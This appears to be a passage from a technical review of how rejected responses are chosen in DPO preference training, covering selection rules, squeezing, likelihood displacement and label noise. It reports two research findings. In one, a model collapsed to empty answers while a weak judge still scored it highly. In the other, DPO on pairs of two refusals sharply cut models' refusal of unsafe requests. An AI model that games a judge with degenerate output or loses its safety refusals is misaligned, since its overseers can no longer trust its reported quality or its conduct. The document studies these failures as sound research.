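At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal way to choose rejected answers is close to random sampling from the reference policy, and almost half of the rejected answers are correct. This works because the chosen answers are also samples from the reference policy, so half of them are wrong. A slight difference between the chosen and rejected distributions is enough, because DPO raises their ratio to the tenth power.

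The formula gives little reason to select rejected responses by uncertainty. Sydney is four times as common as Melbourne in the reference policy, and this ratio stays the same in both ideal distributions because the target reduces both errors by the same factor. Whenever a target reduces all errors by the same factor, random draws from the model's wrong samples already have the right proportions, as in the contrastive divergence argument. A rule that favours confident or unlikely errors would be ideal only for a target that reduces some errors more than others.

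Won and colleagues tested the formula on synthetic distributions over a fixed set of classes. In these tests, DPO recovered the target and came closer to it than four other losses did. They also trained Mistral 7B on real preference data, but those experiments tested other parts of their theory. Using the formula for a real model would be difficult because a developer would have to know the target's probabilities in advance.

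Most developers who pick rejected responses are in neither situation. They grade the candidates first, so correct answers appear only on the chosen side and wrong answers only on the rejected side. The ratio in the DPO formula is then infinite or zero, and the optimum eliminates every wrong answer that the data cover, regardless of which ones the developer rejected most often. The choice of rejected response still affects which wrong answers the data cover and how quickly training reduces them, and both matter when training is short.

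### Active selection against random pairs

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask whether using uncertainty is worth the effort in online DPO. They compare random pairs with pairs chosen by a version of Muldrew and colleagues' combined method, using the same number of labels and training steps. This version narrows down the prompts by entropy, then keeps the pairs with the largest gap between DPO's implicit rewards.

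Oh and colleagues used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The judges included three reward models of different strengths and three versions of GPT-5. After training, they measured how often the judge preferred the new model's responses to those of the fine-tuned model it started from. They also measured the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to detect any loss of general ability.

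Across 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random selection had the higher win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. With GPT-5 judges, random selection won all six comparisons. The figures are win rates in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Task | Model | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5 mini | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5 mini | 85.1 | 66.4 |
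| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | GPT-5 mini | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5 mini | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5 nano | 53.4 | 49.1 |

On the instruction task, the 7B model performed about as well after training with active selection as before. This is a worse result for active selection than the "negligible improvements" Oh and colleagues describe in their abstract.

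Win rates alone can be misleading here. In one run, with the Beaver safety model as judge, Gemma 2B gradually stopped answering. By step 500, all 16 responses checked were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%.

Active selection sometimes seemed to prevent this sort of damage. For Gemma on harmlessness, random selection lowered average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa, the weakest judge, while active selection changed it by less than half a point with either judge. But the standard deviations for random selection were 15.9 and 14.1 points, so the losses came from only some of the runs. Active selection had similar failures elsewhere. On the instruction task with DeBERTa, it lowered Llama's accuracy by 9.4 points on average, while random selection raised it by 1.1. The standard deviation for active selection was 18.9 points, which is consistent with one of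 the three runs losing about 31 points and the other two gaining slightly. Over all 27 combinations, average losses of more than 9 points occurred six times with random selection and three times with active selection. Because each average comes from only three runs, this is weak evidence that active selection makes training safer.

Active selection also took 181 seconds for each cycle of selecting data and updating the model, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Part of that time went into generating a larger pool of candidates. Only scoring the wrong answers in an existing pool would take much less time.

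The experiment tests the choice of rejected response only indirectly, because the judge decides which of the two selected responses to reject. The results could look the same if active selection found more useful rejected responses but worse prompts. Oh and colleagues suggest that samples from the current model are already informative enough for random selection to work well, but they did not test this explanation separately.

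Oh and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, who found that the combined method beat random selection. The two studies may have used the reward gap in opposite ways, since Oh and colleagues choose the pairs the model is most certain about and Xu and colleagues describe favouring uncertain ones. Xu and colleagues' labeller also had reference answers, so its labels were probably more reliable than a judge's opinion of two harmless replies.

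### Random rejected answers in a small dataset

Even random selection can have different effects on different models. In *Conditional Information Retrieval for Longitudinal Survey Harmonisation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two 7B models to name a survey question's concept, such as "allergies; cats", which a search system then used to find equivalent questions in other surveys. For DPO, the chosen response was the correct concept and the rejected response was a random concept from the rest of the dataset, drawn again for each pass through the 611 training examples.

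The figures are mean average precision for the top ten search results, a measure that is higher when the matching questions appear nearer the top. The first model was an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5, and the second was a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 73.0 | 74.2 | 69.9 |
| Distilled reasoning | 74.4 | 77.0 | 75.6 |

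Fine-tuning on the correct concepts worked better than DPO for both models, which fits the view that most of the improvement comes from the chosen responses. But DPO made the instruction-tuned model worse than it was before training, while it improved the reasoning model. Li and colleagues also report that redrawing the rejected concepts affected the two models differently, which they say needs further study.

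Random concepts are mostly easy to reject. For a question about cat allergies, a random draw will usually give an unrelated subject and only rarely a close one such as "allergies; bee stings". Li and colleagues say search systems get this kind of close distinction wrong. They did not try choosing rejected concepts by similarity or by the model's confidence in them, so their results don't show whether a more careful choice would have helped.

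## What pushing down a likely or an unlikely response does to the model

DPO can leave a model worse than it was before training, as it did with one of the two models that learned from random survey concepts. Two lines of research explain how rejected responses can do this damage, but their recommendations seem to conflict. One is to avoid rejected responses to which the model assigns low probability. The other is to avoid rejected responses that are too similar to the chosen one, which often include the model's confident errors. Both lines of research start from how lowering one token's probability affects all the other tokens.

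### One step on a single token

Let $z_i$ be the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability after the softmax. The derivative of the log-probability of token $l$ with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_l}{\partial z_i} = \mathbf{1}[i = l] - p_i$$

When training pushes token $l$ down, the logit of $l$ falls by an amount proportional to $1 - p_l$, and every other logit rises in proportion to that token's probability. Of these other tokens, the ones that were already most likely therefore rise the most.

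Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital answers Sydney 90% of the time, Canberra 9% and Melbourne 1%. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 on the logits. A real training step is much smaller. Entropy is in nats.

| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.36 |
| After pushing down Melbourne | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.19 |
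| After pushing down Sydney | 0.882 | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.40 |

Pushing down Melbourne adds 0.90 to Sydney's logit but only 0.09 to Canberra's. Although Melbourne's probability was only 1%, Canberra loses more than half of its own, and the model becomes more confident in Sydney, the wrong answer. Pushing down Sydney instead raises Canberra's probability slightly and spreads the distribution out.

The damage does not keep growing as the rejected token becomes less likely. If Melbourne had started at 0.001 and Canberra at 0.099, Canberra would have fallen to 0.047, about the same proportional drop. The damage depends more on how concentrated the rest of the distribution is. With four answers at 0.40, 0.35, 0.24 and 0.01, the same push on the last one gives 0.43, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.003, so the other probabilities change little.

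The worst response to reject is therefore one with many positions where the model was nearly sure of a different token. Response E in the invented pool is one, so if an entropy rule wrongly selects it as a confident error, training also has the side effects of rejecting an unlikely response.

DPO also pushes up a chosen response, which changes the result at the first token where the two responses differ. The preceding text is the same for both, so both pushes act on the same probabilities. The $p_i$ terms cancel, the chosen token's logit rises by one unit, the rejected token's falls by one, and no other logit moves. With Canberra chosen, rejecting Melbourne gives Canberra a probability of 0.21 and Sydney 0.78 after the step, while rejecting Sydney gives Canberra 0.42. The earlier argument for rejecting the common error therefore also applies to a single training step.

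After the first position where the two responses differ, the upward and downward pushes no longer cancel. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response's later tokens in contexts where it doesn't directly raise the probability of any token. The unwanted rise in already likely tokens therefore happens mainly in the text after the first difference.

The same formula shows why training against a confident error may change the model slowly at first. A unit step that pushes down a token with probability 0.95 lowers its logit by only 0.05. If Sydney has probability 0.95 and Canberra has the remaining 0.05, six steps that only push Sydney down leave it at 0.89, and bringing it below one half takes twelve. If each step also pushes Canberra up, Sydney falls below one half in two steps, ignoring DPO's weight on the pair. So the slow start mostly affects tokens that have no chosen token competing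 with them, such as those in the confident sentences that often follow a mistake.

### The squeezing effect in language models

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this movement of probability the squeezing effect. They prove that, for a single softmax prediction, pushing down a token lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other token. They also describe tendencies that are not guaranteed. Likely tokens generally gain probability while unlikely ones lose it, and the effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is more concentrated or the token being pushed down is less likely.

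To look for the effect in language models, they trained Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked how the log-probabilities of many kinds of text changed during training, including the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and scrambled words.

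The margin between chosen and rejected responses kept growing as DPO continued, but the probability of almost every tracked response fell, including the chosen responses and their rephrasings. The probability fell more slowly for rephrasings of the chosen responses than for rephrasings of the rejected ones, so the model was learning the preference while making both kinds of response less likely.

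The missing probability went to the model's most likely tokens. At each position in the chosen response, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning with a similar learning rate had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses only from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens need not form a good answer, and a model that concentrates probability on them can start repeating phrases. This may be why Rafailov and colleagues' model wrote "when" over and over.

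Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why DPO often works better on samples from the model being trained. In a fixed dataset written by others, the rejected response probably has a low probability under the model, and squeezing is strongest in that case. They also found that the decline was faster in models with more fine-tuning before DPO, as expected if fine-tuning makes predictions more concentrated.

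The proof covers one push on one prediction, while the curves result from thousands of steps that combine pushes up and down. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the interaction is more complicated in practice. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) links squeezing to "easy" rejected responses in models that handle images and text. The loss on these responses is already small, but DPO's weight often doesn't shrink enough to suppress their gradient.

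Squeezing can also help. If the model had given Canberra a probability of 0.90 and Sydney 0.09, pushing down Melbourne would have raised Canberra, the correct answer, to 0.956. Whether pushing down an unlikely response is harmful depends largely on whether the model's most likely output is already good.

### When the chosen response loses probability

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so it can improve even when both probabilities fall. If the chosen response goes from 0.40 to 0.20 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.01, the ratio rises from 4 to 20. The 0.29 of probability they lose goes to other responses.

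In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". They consider it benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Earlier researchers had blamed long responses, conflicts between training examples, or a model's limited capacity. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on a single prompt with one-word answers.

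Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The model was first fine-tuned on the chosen words, then trained with DPO on one random prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
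| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none listed |

The last row is harmless, though it looks the most dramatic, because the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". The other three are more worrying because the model moved toward the opposite answer when the chosen and rejected words meant nearly the same.

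None of this could happen if training could adjust each logit freely. In a pair of one-word answers, the chosen word's logit would rise, the rejected word's would fall, and the chosen word would always gain probability. The cause must be in parameters that the words share. A language model summarises the text so far in a vector, the hidden embedding, and computes each token's logit as the dot product of this vector with a vector for that token. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what the two have in common, including their negative meaning, and the resulting direction may point toward "Yes".

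For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as if training could set them directly, and it replaces a set of coefficients with 1s. Those coefficients were mostly positive in the models checked.

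CHES depends on length as well as similarity. Two identical responses score zero, but a rejected response whose sum is $2H_w$ scores $\|H_w\|^2$, which is well above zero. So, in pairs with high scores, Razin and colleagues found that the rejected response was often the longer one. They divide out length when they use the score to filter data.

They tested the prediction on UltraFeedback by ranking all pairs by CHES and training a separate model on each of five groups of 512, from the lowest scores to the highest. The damage increased with each higher-scoring group. Training on pairs with high scores greatly reduced the probability of the chosen responses, while training on pairs with low scores raised it. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that turn one response into the other and the dot product of the last hidden embeddings, did not predict the damage. Word overlap is therefore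 a poor substitute for the model's own representation for finding pairs that are too similar.

### Two refusals in one pair

Razin and colleagues' most serious example involves safety training. They took instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two responses from the model and labeled a refusal as preferred over an answer that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one.

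In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. This happened even though the responses were sampled from the model itself. These rejected responses would be preferable on Ren and Sutherland's account because the model was likely to write them.

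The result is a strong reason for caution about pushing down confident responses, but a weaker one when those responses are errors. When both responses refuse an unsafe request, both are correct, whichever one the reward model preferred. A developer who separates acceptable from unacceptable responses before choosing the rejected one would not form these pairs. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, which suggests that the reward model's small preferences were not the main cause. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also lowered the refusal rate in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

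### Gradient entanglement

The two warnings fit together better than they first appear to. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. DPO moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step of size $s$, which includes DPO's weight, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx s\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx s\big(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

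The margin grows by $s\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the change in each response's log-probability also depends on the other response's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues named gradient entanglement. For example, if $g_w = (1, 0)$, $g_l = (2, 1)$ and $s = 0.1$, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 0.1, the rejected one's falls by 0.3, and the margin rises by 0.2.

With $\phi$ for the angle between the two gradients, the chosen response loses probability when

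$$\|g_l\| \cos\phi > \|g_w\|$$

CHES has the same form, with sums of hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The left side of the inequality is the product of a length and an overlap. The first warning is about the length, because an unlikely rejected response usually has a long gradient, with $1 - p$ close to 1 at many of its tokens. The second is about the overlap, which is high when the rejected response is similar to the chosen one.

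A response can be high on one factor and still do little harm. Gibberish has a long gradient, but that gradient should overlap little with a good answer's. A confident error's gradient may overlap a lot, but it is short if the model was nearly sure of most of the tokens. The most harmful response to push down would be an unlikely one that closely resembles the chosen response, such as another model's rewording of it.

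The chosen response's probability also matters. If it is already high, $g_w$ is short, and a modest push from the rejected response can outweigh $g_w$. This could partly explain why longer fine-tuning before DPO made the decline faster in Ren and Sutherland's experiments.

Uncertainty scores give only a rough estimate of the length of the rejected response's gradient, and they don't measure the overlap. A developer who ranks candidates by surprisal or entropy therefore has no direct control over that half of the condition.

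Shared text is one source of overlap. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, an anonymous conference submission, cites an analysis by Yan and colleagues in which tokens common to both responses make the gradients interfere. The gradients of these tokens cancel exactly in $g_w - g_l$ when the tokens come before the first difference between the responses, but only partially when they come after it, because the contexts then differ. In the answers "Canberra, which lies in the south-east" and "Sydney, which lies in the south-east", DPO raises the probability of the shared clause after one city and lowers it after the other. A network that treats the two contexts as nearly the same will apply part of each change to both.

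The same submission argues that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the gradient on the chosen side vanishes while the gradient on the rejected side keeps growing. Like the $1/\pi_\theta$ factor discussed earlier, this holds only for derivatives with respect to the probabilities themselves. When DPO updates the network's parameters, it gives equal weight to raising the chosen response's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's. Any imbalance therefore has to come from the lengths and overlap of the two log-probabilities' gradients with respect to those parameters.

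### How the predictions compare with experiments

The damage seems to depend on both how unlikely the rejected response is and how much it has in common with the chosen one. In the distillation experiments of *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, rejecting gibberish didn't help, but it also didn't do the severe harm we would expect if low probability alone caused the damage. This is probably because gibberish has almost nothing in common with the chosen programs. In the test that varied only which of eight wrong programs to reject, rejecting the less likely ones worked slightly better, perhaps because even those were still quite predictable token by token.

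Those experiments also fit the entropy changes in the worked example. Pushing down likely tokens flattens the distribution, which harms random samples more than it harms the model's most likely answer. This could explain why learning to reject its own programs hurt the 14B student's sampled answers much more than its most likely ones. The student had just learned from GPT-4o's programs, so its most likely output was probably good, and squeezing some probability toward it may have helped. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers did not report entropy for this comparison.

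Displacement predicts performance less reliably than the refusal experiment might suggest. In the same distillation study, changes in the chosen response's probability did not predict which source of rejected programs worked best. Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, since DPO has improved many models there.

A drop in the chosen responses' probability below the reference can still be a useful warning sign. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 combinations of $\beta$, learning rate and training length on agents that handle customer requests. One combination improved results in three areas of the benchmark, another reduced the banking score to 0.01, and a third made the agent lose much of its ability in the airline and retail tasks. Checking whether the chosen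 responses had stayed above their reference probability was a better way to select a saved model than using the margin or the accuracy on pairs.

Research on recommendation systems gives some evidence against using easy rejected items. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied versions of DPO that compare one chosen item with many rejected ones. Adding more rejected items sometimes made recommendations worse even though the training loss kept falling. They attribute this to items that the model can already tell apart from the chosen one, which dominate the gradient and leave little influence for the few near the boundary of the user's taste. Their loss differs from ordinary DPO, which weights each pair separately, so the result doesn't carry over directly to choosing a single rejected response.

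### Early and late pushes

The effect of a single step can also differ from the effect of a whole training run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues object to extending the squeezing argument from one to the other, because later pushes on chosen responses may change or undo the effect. Curves of total probability cannot show whether this happens, because they combine the effects of pushes on chosen and rejected responses.

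Wang and colleagues separate them by working backwards. They train a model with DPO, let the final version answer a set of new prompts, and treat those answers as the place where training was heading. Then they return to saved versions from earlier in the run. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ for the average surprisal of the final answers, they compute for each half of the DPO loss

$$\delta = \big\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}},\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \big\rangle$$

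A positive score means that a small step on that half of the update, either the push up or the push down, makes the final answers more likely. Because gradients add up, the two scores can be computed separately at the same point in training. The score for a full training step almost perfectly matched the actual change after it.

When training only pushed responses down, as in methods for removing unwanted knowledge, the score stayed positive throughout. The downward pushes were steadily moving the model toward something, as expected from the squeezing argument. In DPO on UltraFeedback, however, the pushes on chosen responses moved the model toward its final answers for new prompts of the same kind, while the pushes on rejected responses did not clearly do so.

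For prompts from another dataset, HH-RLHF, the upward pushes at first moved a Pythia model toward its final answers, while the downward pushes moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. A Qwen 3 model showed a similar change, with the rejected responses contributing steadily only in the later phase.

If this pattern is general, rejected responses may matter more for unfamiliar prompts than for prompts like those in training, and they may contribute mostly late in training. Most comparisons of selection rules train briefly and test on similar tasks, so they could underestimate how much the choice of rejected responses matters. But the score doesn't measure quality. If squeezing had left the final model with repetitive answers, a push toward repetition would count as positive. Wang and colleagues also didn't vary how likely the rejected responses were.

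They then changed the relative strength of the two pushes during training and reported improvements over the unmodified methods in preference alignment, reasoning and tool use. A developer could presumably also change the selection rule during training, much as HPS moves from easy to hard rejected responses.

### Remedies for squeezing

Ren and Sutherland's own remedy is to make the rejected response likely before pushing it down. They fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then run DPO as usual. In a comparison with the usual procedure, ChatGPT and Claude 3 judged the answers:

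| Passes of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge (%) | Win rate, Claude 3 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

The model starts slightly behind, as expected after training it to imitate worse answers, but later pulls ahead. Other responses also lose probability more slowly. The size of the benefit depends on the judge, and it is small after two passes when Claude 3 is the judge.

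Sampling the rejected response from the model has a similar effect, without first teaching the model bad answers. This is the best argument based on training mechanics for choosing likely responses as the rejected ones. However, neither approach reduces the overlap between the two gradients, so neither would have prevented the collapse in refusals.

### Remedies for displacement

Razin and colleagues recommend removing pairs whose two responses are too similar. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop in refusals, and keeping up to 15% gave similar results. When they kept more, refusal rates fell again. Computing the scores requires only one pass of the data through the model. Razin and colleagues only filtered existing pairs, but a developer with several wrong answers to the same prompt could apply the same idea by choosing one with a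 low CHES score as the rejected response.

A common alternative is to add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, which directly raises that response's probability regardless of the rejected response's effect. Adding this loss also stopped the drop in refusals, but filtering increased refusals more.

Cho and colleagues point out that the extra loss is hard to tune. Its weight, $\alpha$, stays fixed while DPO's weight shrinks. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the extra push on the chosen response is 20 times as strong as DPO's at the first step, and the ratio keeps growing. Training can then turn into imitation of the chosen responses and move the model far from the reference policy. When $\alpha$ is 0.1 or below, their analysis shows little improvement over plain DPO.

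Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can gain from the rejected side. It replaces the model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l) + (1 - \lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Even if $\pi_\theta(y_l)$ falls to zero, the mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, eliminating the rejected response can at most double the ratio in the loss. After that, the only way to reduce the loss further is to raise the chosen response.

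This leads to a guarantee with a short proof. If the loss for a pair never rises above its starting value, then $\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l)$ stays at or above $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$. Combining this with the lower limit on the mixture gives

$$\pi_\theta(y_w) \ge (1 - \lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)$$

A chosen response that starts with probability 0.40 cannot drop below 0.20 when $\lambda = 0.5$. This is a strict limit for a long response, because its log-probability can fall by only 0.69. But Cho and colleagues prove this limit for a dataset with a single pair. With thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss for some pairs rises, and the guarantee does not cover those pairs.

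Bounded-DPO helps less with squeezing at the start. The strength of its push on the rejected response, relative to the push on the chosen one, is

$$\frac{\lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l)}{\lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

At the first step, this ratio equals $\lambda$ for every rejected response, however unlikely. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it falls to about 0.01 by the time the response's probability has dropped to 1% of its original value. The method therefore prevents training from pushing the same response down indefinitely, but it does not distinguish responses that were initially likely from those that were initially unlikely.

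### Training only where the responses diverge

Another approach is to train on fewer tokens. *Aligning Where It Matters* (Li, 2026) proposes Critical-Branch DPO for recommendation systems in which a language model names an item by writing a short sequence of codes. The early codes describe the item broadly and the later ones narrow it down. Li found that a pretrained model's advantage lies almost entirely in the early codes.

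Ordinary DPO adds up the margins of all the codes, so the later codes can interfere with learning the first in two ways. They can make the total margin large before the model has learned to prefer the right first code, which weakens the training signal. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and the later codes have already contributed 30 to the margin, the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is about 0.05 instead of 0.5, so the first code, which is the decision that matters, gets a tenth of the signal. Gradients from the later codes can also work against the gradient from the first.

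Critical-Branch DPO applies the preference loss only at the first code where the chosen and rejected responses differ, which guarantees that the margin there increases. Li reports that the method works on two datasets of short-video recommendations. By the earlier calculation, it should also avoid most squeezing, because the terms that raise the probability of already likely tokens cancel there.

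It would not prevent every kind of displacement. In the experiment with "No" and "Never", the first difference was the entire response, and "No" still lost probability to "Yes". This can happen because the guarantee covers only the margin between the chosen and rejected tokens, which can grow even as the chosen token becomes less likely.

The method is also harder to apply to ordinary text. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ at the first word because one begins with "Let" and the other with "We". *Critical Tokens Matter* instead samples many continuations from different points in a solution to find the tokens that most affect whether it fails. These often aren't the tokens that contain the visible error. *ConfPO* requires less computation and selects the tokens to train on by the model's own confidence in them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which extends the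 squeezing analysis to reinforcement learning, describes a score for finding harmful tokens before an update. In all of these methods, the developer decides which parts of a rejected response to push down, so the choice between whole responses may matter less.

For agents that act in steps, the point where the chosen and rejected runs diverge is easier to find, but the label there still has to be right. The training data for the customer-service agents therefore excluded pairs in which the chosen run contained a mistake before that point, as well as pairs in which the rejected action was correct. After this filtering, DPO raised the share of retail runs with every action correct from 41% to 46%.

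## Mislabelled pairs, pairs that are too difficult, and overfitting

Selecting hard rejected responses can pick out the mistakes a model most needs to unlearn. It can also pick out correct responses that a grader marked as wrong, because both can have a high likelihood or a reward close to the chosen response's. The value of hard rejected responses therefore depends on how many are worse than the chosen ones, and on how repeated training on them affects the model.

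### How selection concentrates label errors

Suppose a grader marks 100 responses as wrong, but 10 of them are correct. A developer who picks at random gets a false negative 10% of the time. Now suppose the selection rule is three times as likely to pick each correct response as each wrong one. The correct responses then count as 30 against 90, so a quarter of the picks are false negatives. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the candidates has the wrong label and the rule favours these candidates by a factor $k$, their share of the picks is

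$$\frac{\varepsilon k}{\varepsilon k + 1 - \varepsilon}$$

| Wrong labels among candidates | Among picks, $k = 3$ | Among picks, $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 17% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% |
| 20% | 43% | 71% |

Rules for hard negatives are likely to pick each correct response more often than each wrong one ($k > 1$). A model that usually answers a question correctly gives its correct answers a high probability, and these answers tend to be close to the chosen response in reward and wording. A rule that prefers unlikely responses can have the opposite effect. If 10% of the candidates are correct and the rule picks each of them a third as often as each wrong one, under 4% of its picks are false negatives.

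*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) measured this concentration for a model that answers questions about images. An audit of 100 apparent failures, where the model's answer did not match the stored label, found 37 wrong labels. For pairs of questions collected without requiring a mismatch, the author disagreed with the stored labels on 16.6%. The two checks may not count errors in the same way, but we should expect a large difference. Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The model's answer then differs from the label on 14% of the questions, and the label is wrong in almost a third of these cases.

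Training on the unverified failures lowered the model's accuracy on a separately labelled test from 87.4% to 80.8%, which was 11.6 points below a model trained only on failures that a committee of checkers had approved. Most of the loss came from negated questions. On these, the model trained on unverified failures did 6 points worse on average with the image than without it, so it had probably learned a pattern in the labels instead of using the image.

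This is good evidence for checking answers a second time before selecting among them. In the first example, a second checker that catches 8 of the 10 false negatives would cut their share of the picks from 25% to about 6%. The benefit will be smaller if both checkers make the same mistakes, which is likely on difficult problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers in reinforcement learning, describes one that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter. A model's correct answers to hard problems may be rare, so a rule that favours unlikely responses could also select these false negatives.

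The review concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while systematic errors on particular inputs can gradually reduce accuracy. Selecting rejected responses can make random errors more systematic, because it picks out mislabelled responses that share a property such as high likelihood.

### Difficult pairs and model size

A pair with a correct label can still be too difficult for a model to learn from. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) first measured difficulty by when DPO learned each pair. A pair's "learned step" is the earliest step after which $\beta m$ stays above 0.4, which means the margin $m$ stays above 40 at the paper's $\beta$ of 0.01. Across four models and ten training subsets for each, DPO learned held-out pairs in much the same order.

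Finding the learned step requires a measurement after every update, so they used validation loss as a substitute that takes less compute. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and computed its DPO loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the losses for each pair. Validation loss and learned step ranked the pairs very similarly, with correlations of about 0.93.

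A pair's validation loss is 0.69 if the trained model has no preference, and 2.30 if the model gives the recorded label a probability of 10%. A high loss therefore means that what the model learned from other pairs contradicts this label. The label might be wrong, or the pair might depend on a distinction the model has not learned. The score does not directly include the reward gap or the rejected response's probability under the reference policy.

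Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did better when they trained on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs. When they trained on all pairs in order from easy to difficult, performance still fell once training reached the difficult ones. On UltraFeedback, the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Gao and colleagues call their filtering method Selective DPO and report that it raises win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16% over ordinary DPO.

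To test whether wrong labels were responsible, they reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs. This did not help, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. But the test can rule out only a very high error rate. If 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave 70% wrong. They ran the test on Argilla, a small dataset with relatively clean labels, although difficult pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs.

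Their comparison of model sizes gives better evidence that difficulty matters in itself. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3B Qwen 2.5 model to 81% for a 14B one. A wrong label is wrong for a model of any size, so label errors alone would not obviously produce this trend. The percentages come from curves fitted to scattered results, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact values.

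Selective DPO drops the whole pair. A developer with several wrong answers to the same prompt could instead keep the prompt and choose an easier rejected response, but these experiments did not test that.

### Fine-tuning on pairs with a small rating gap

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue against discarding difficult pairs. They measure difficulty by the gap between the two responses' quality ratings rather than by validation loss. In DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, a smaller rating gap led to worse results, as in the near-tie experiments described earlier.

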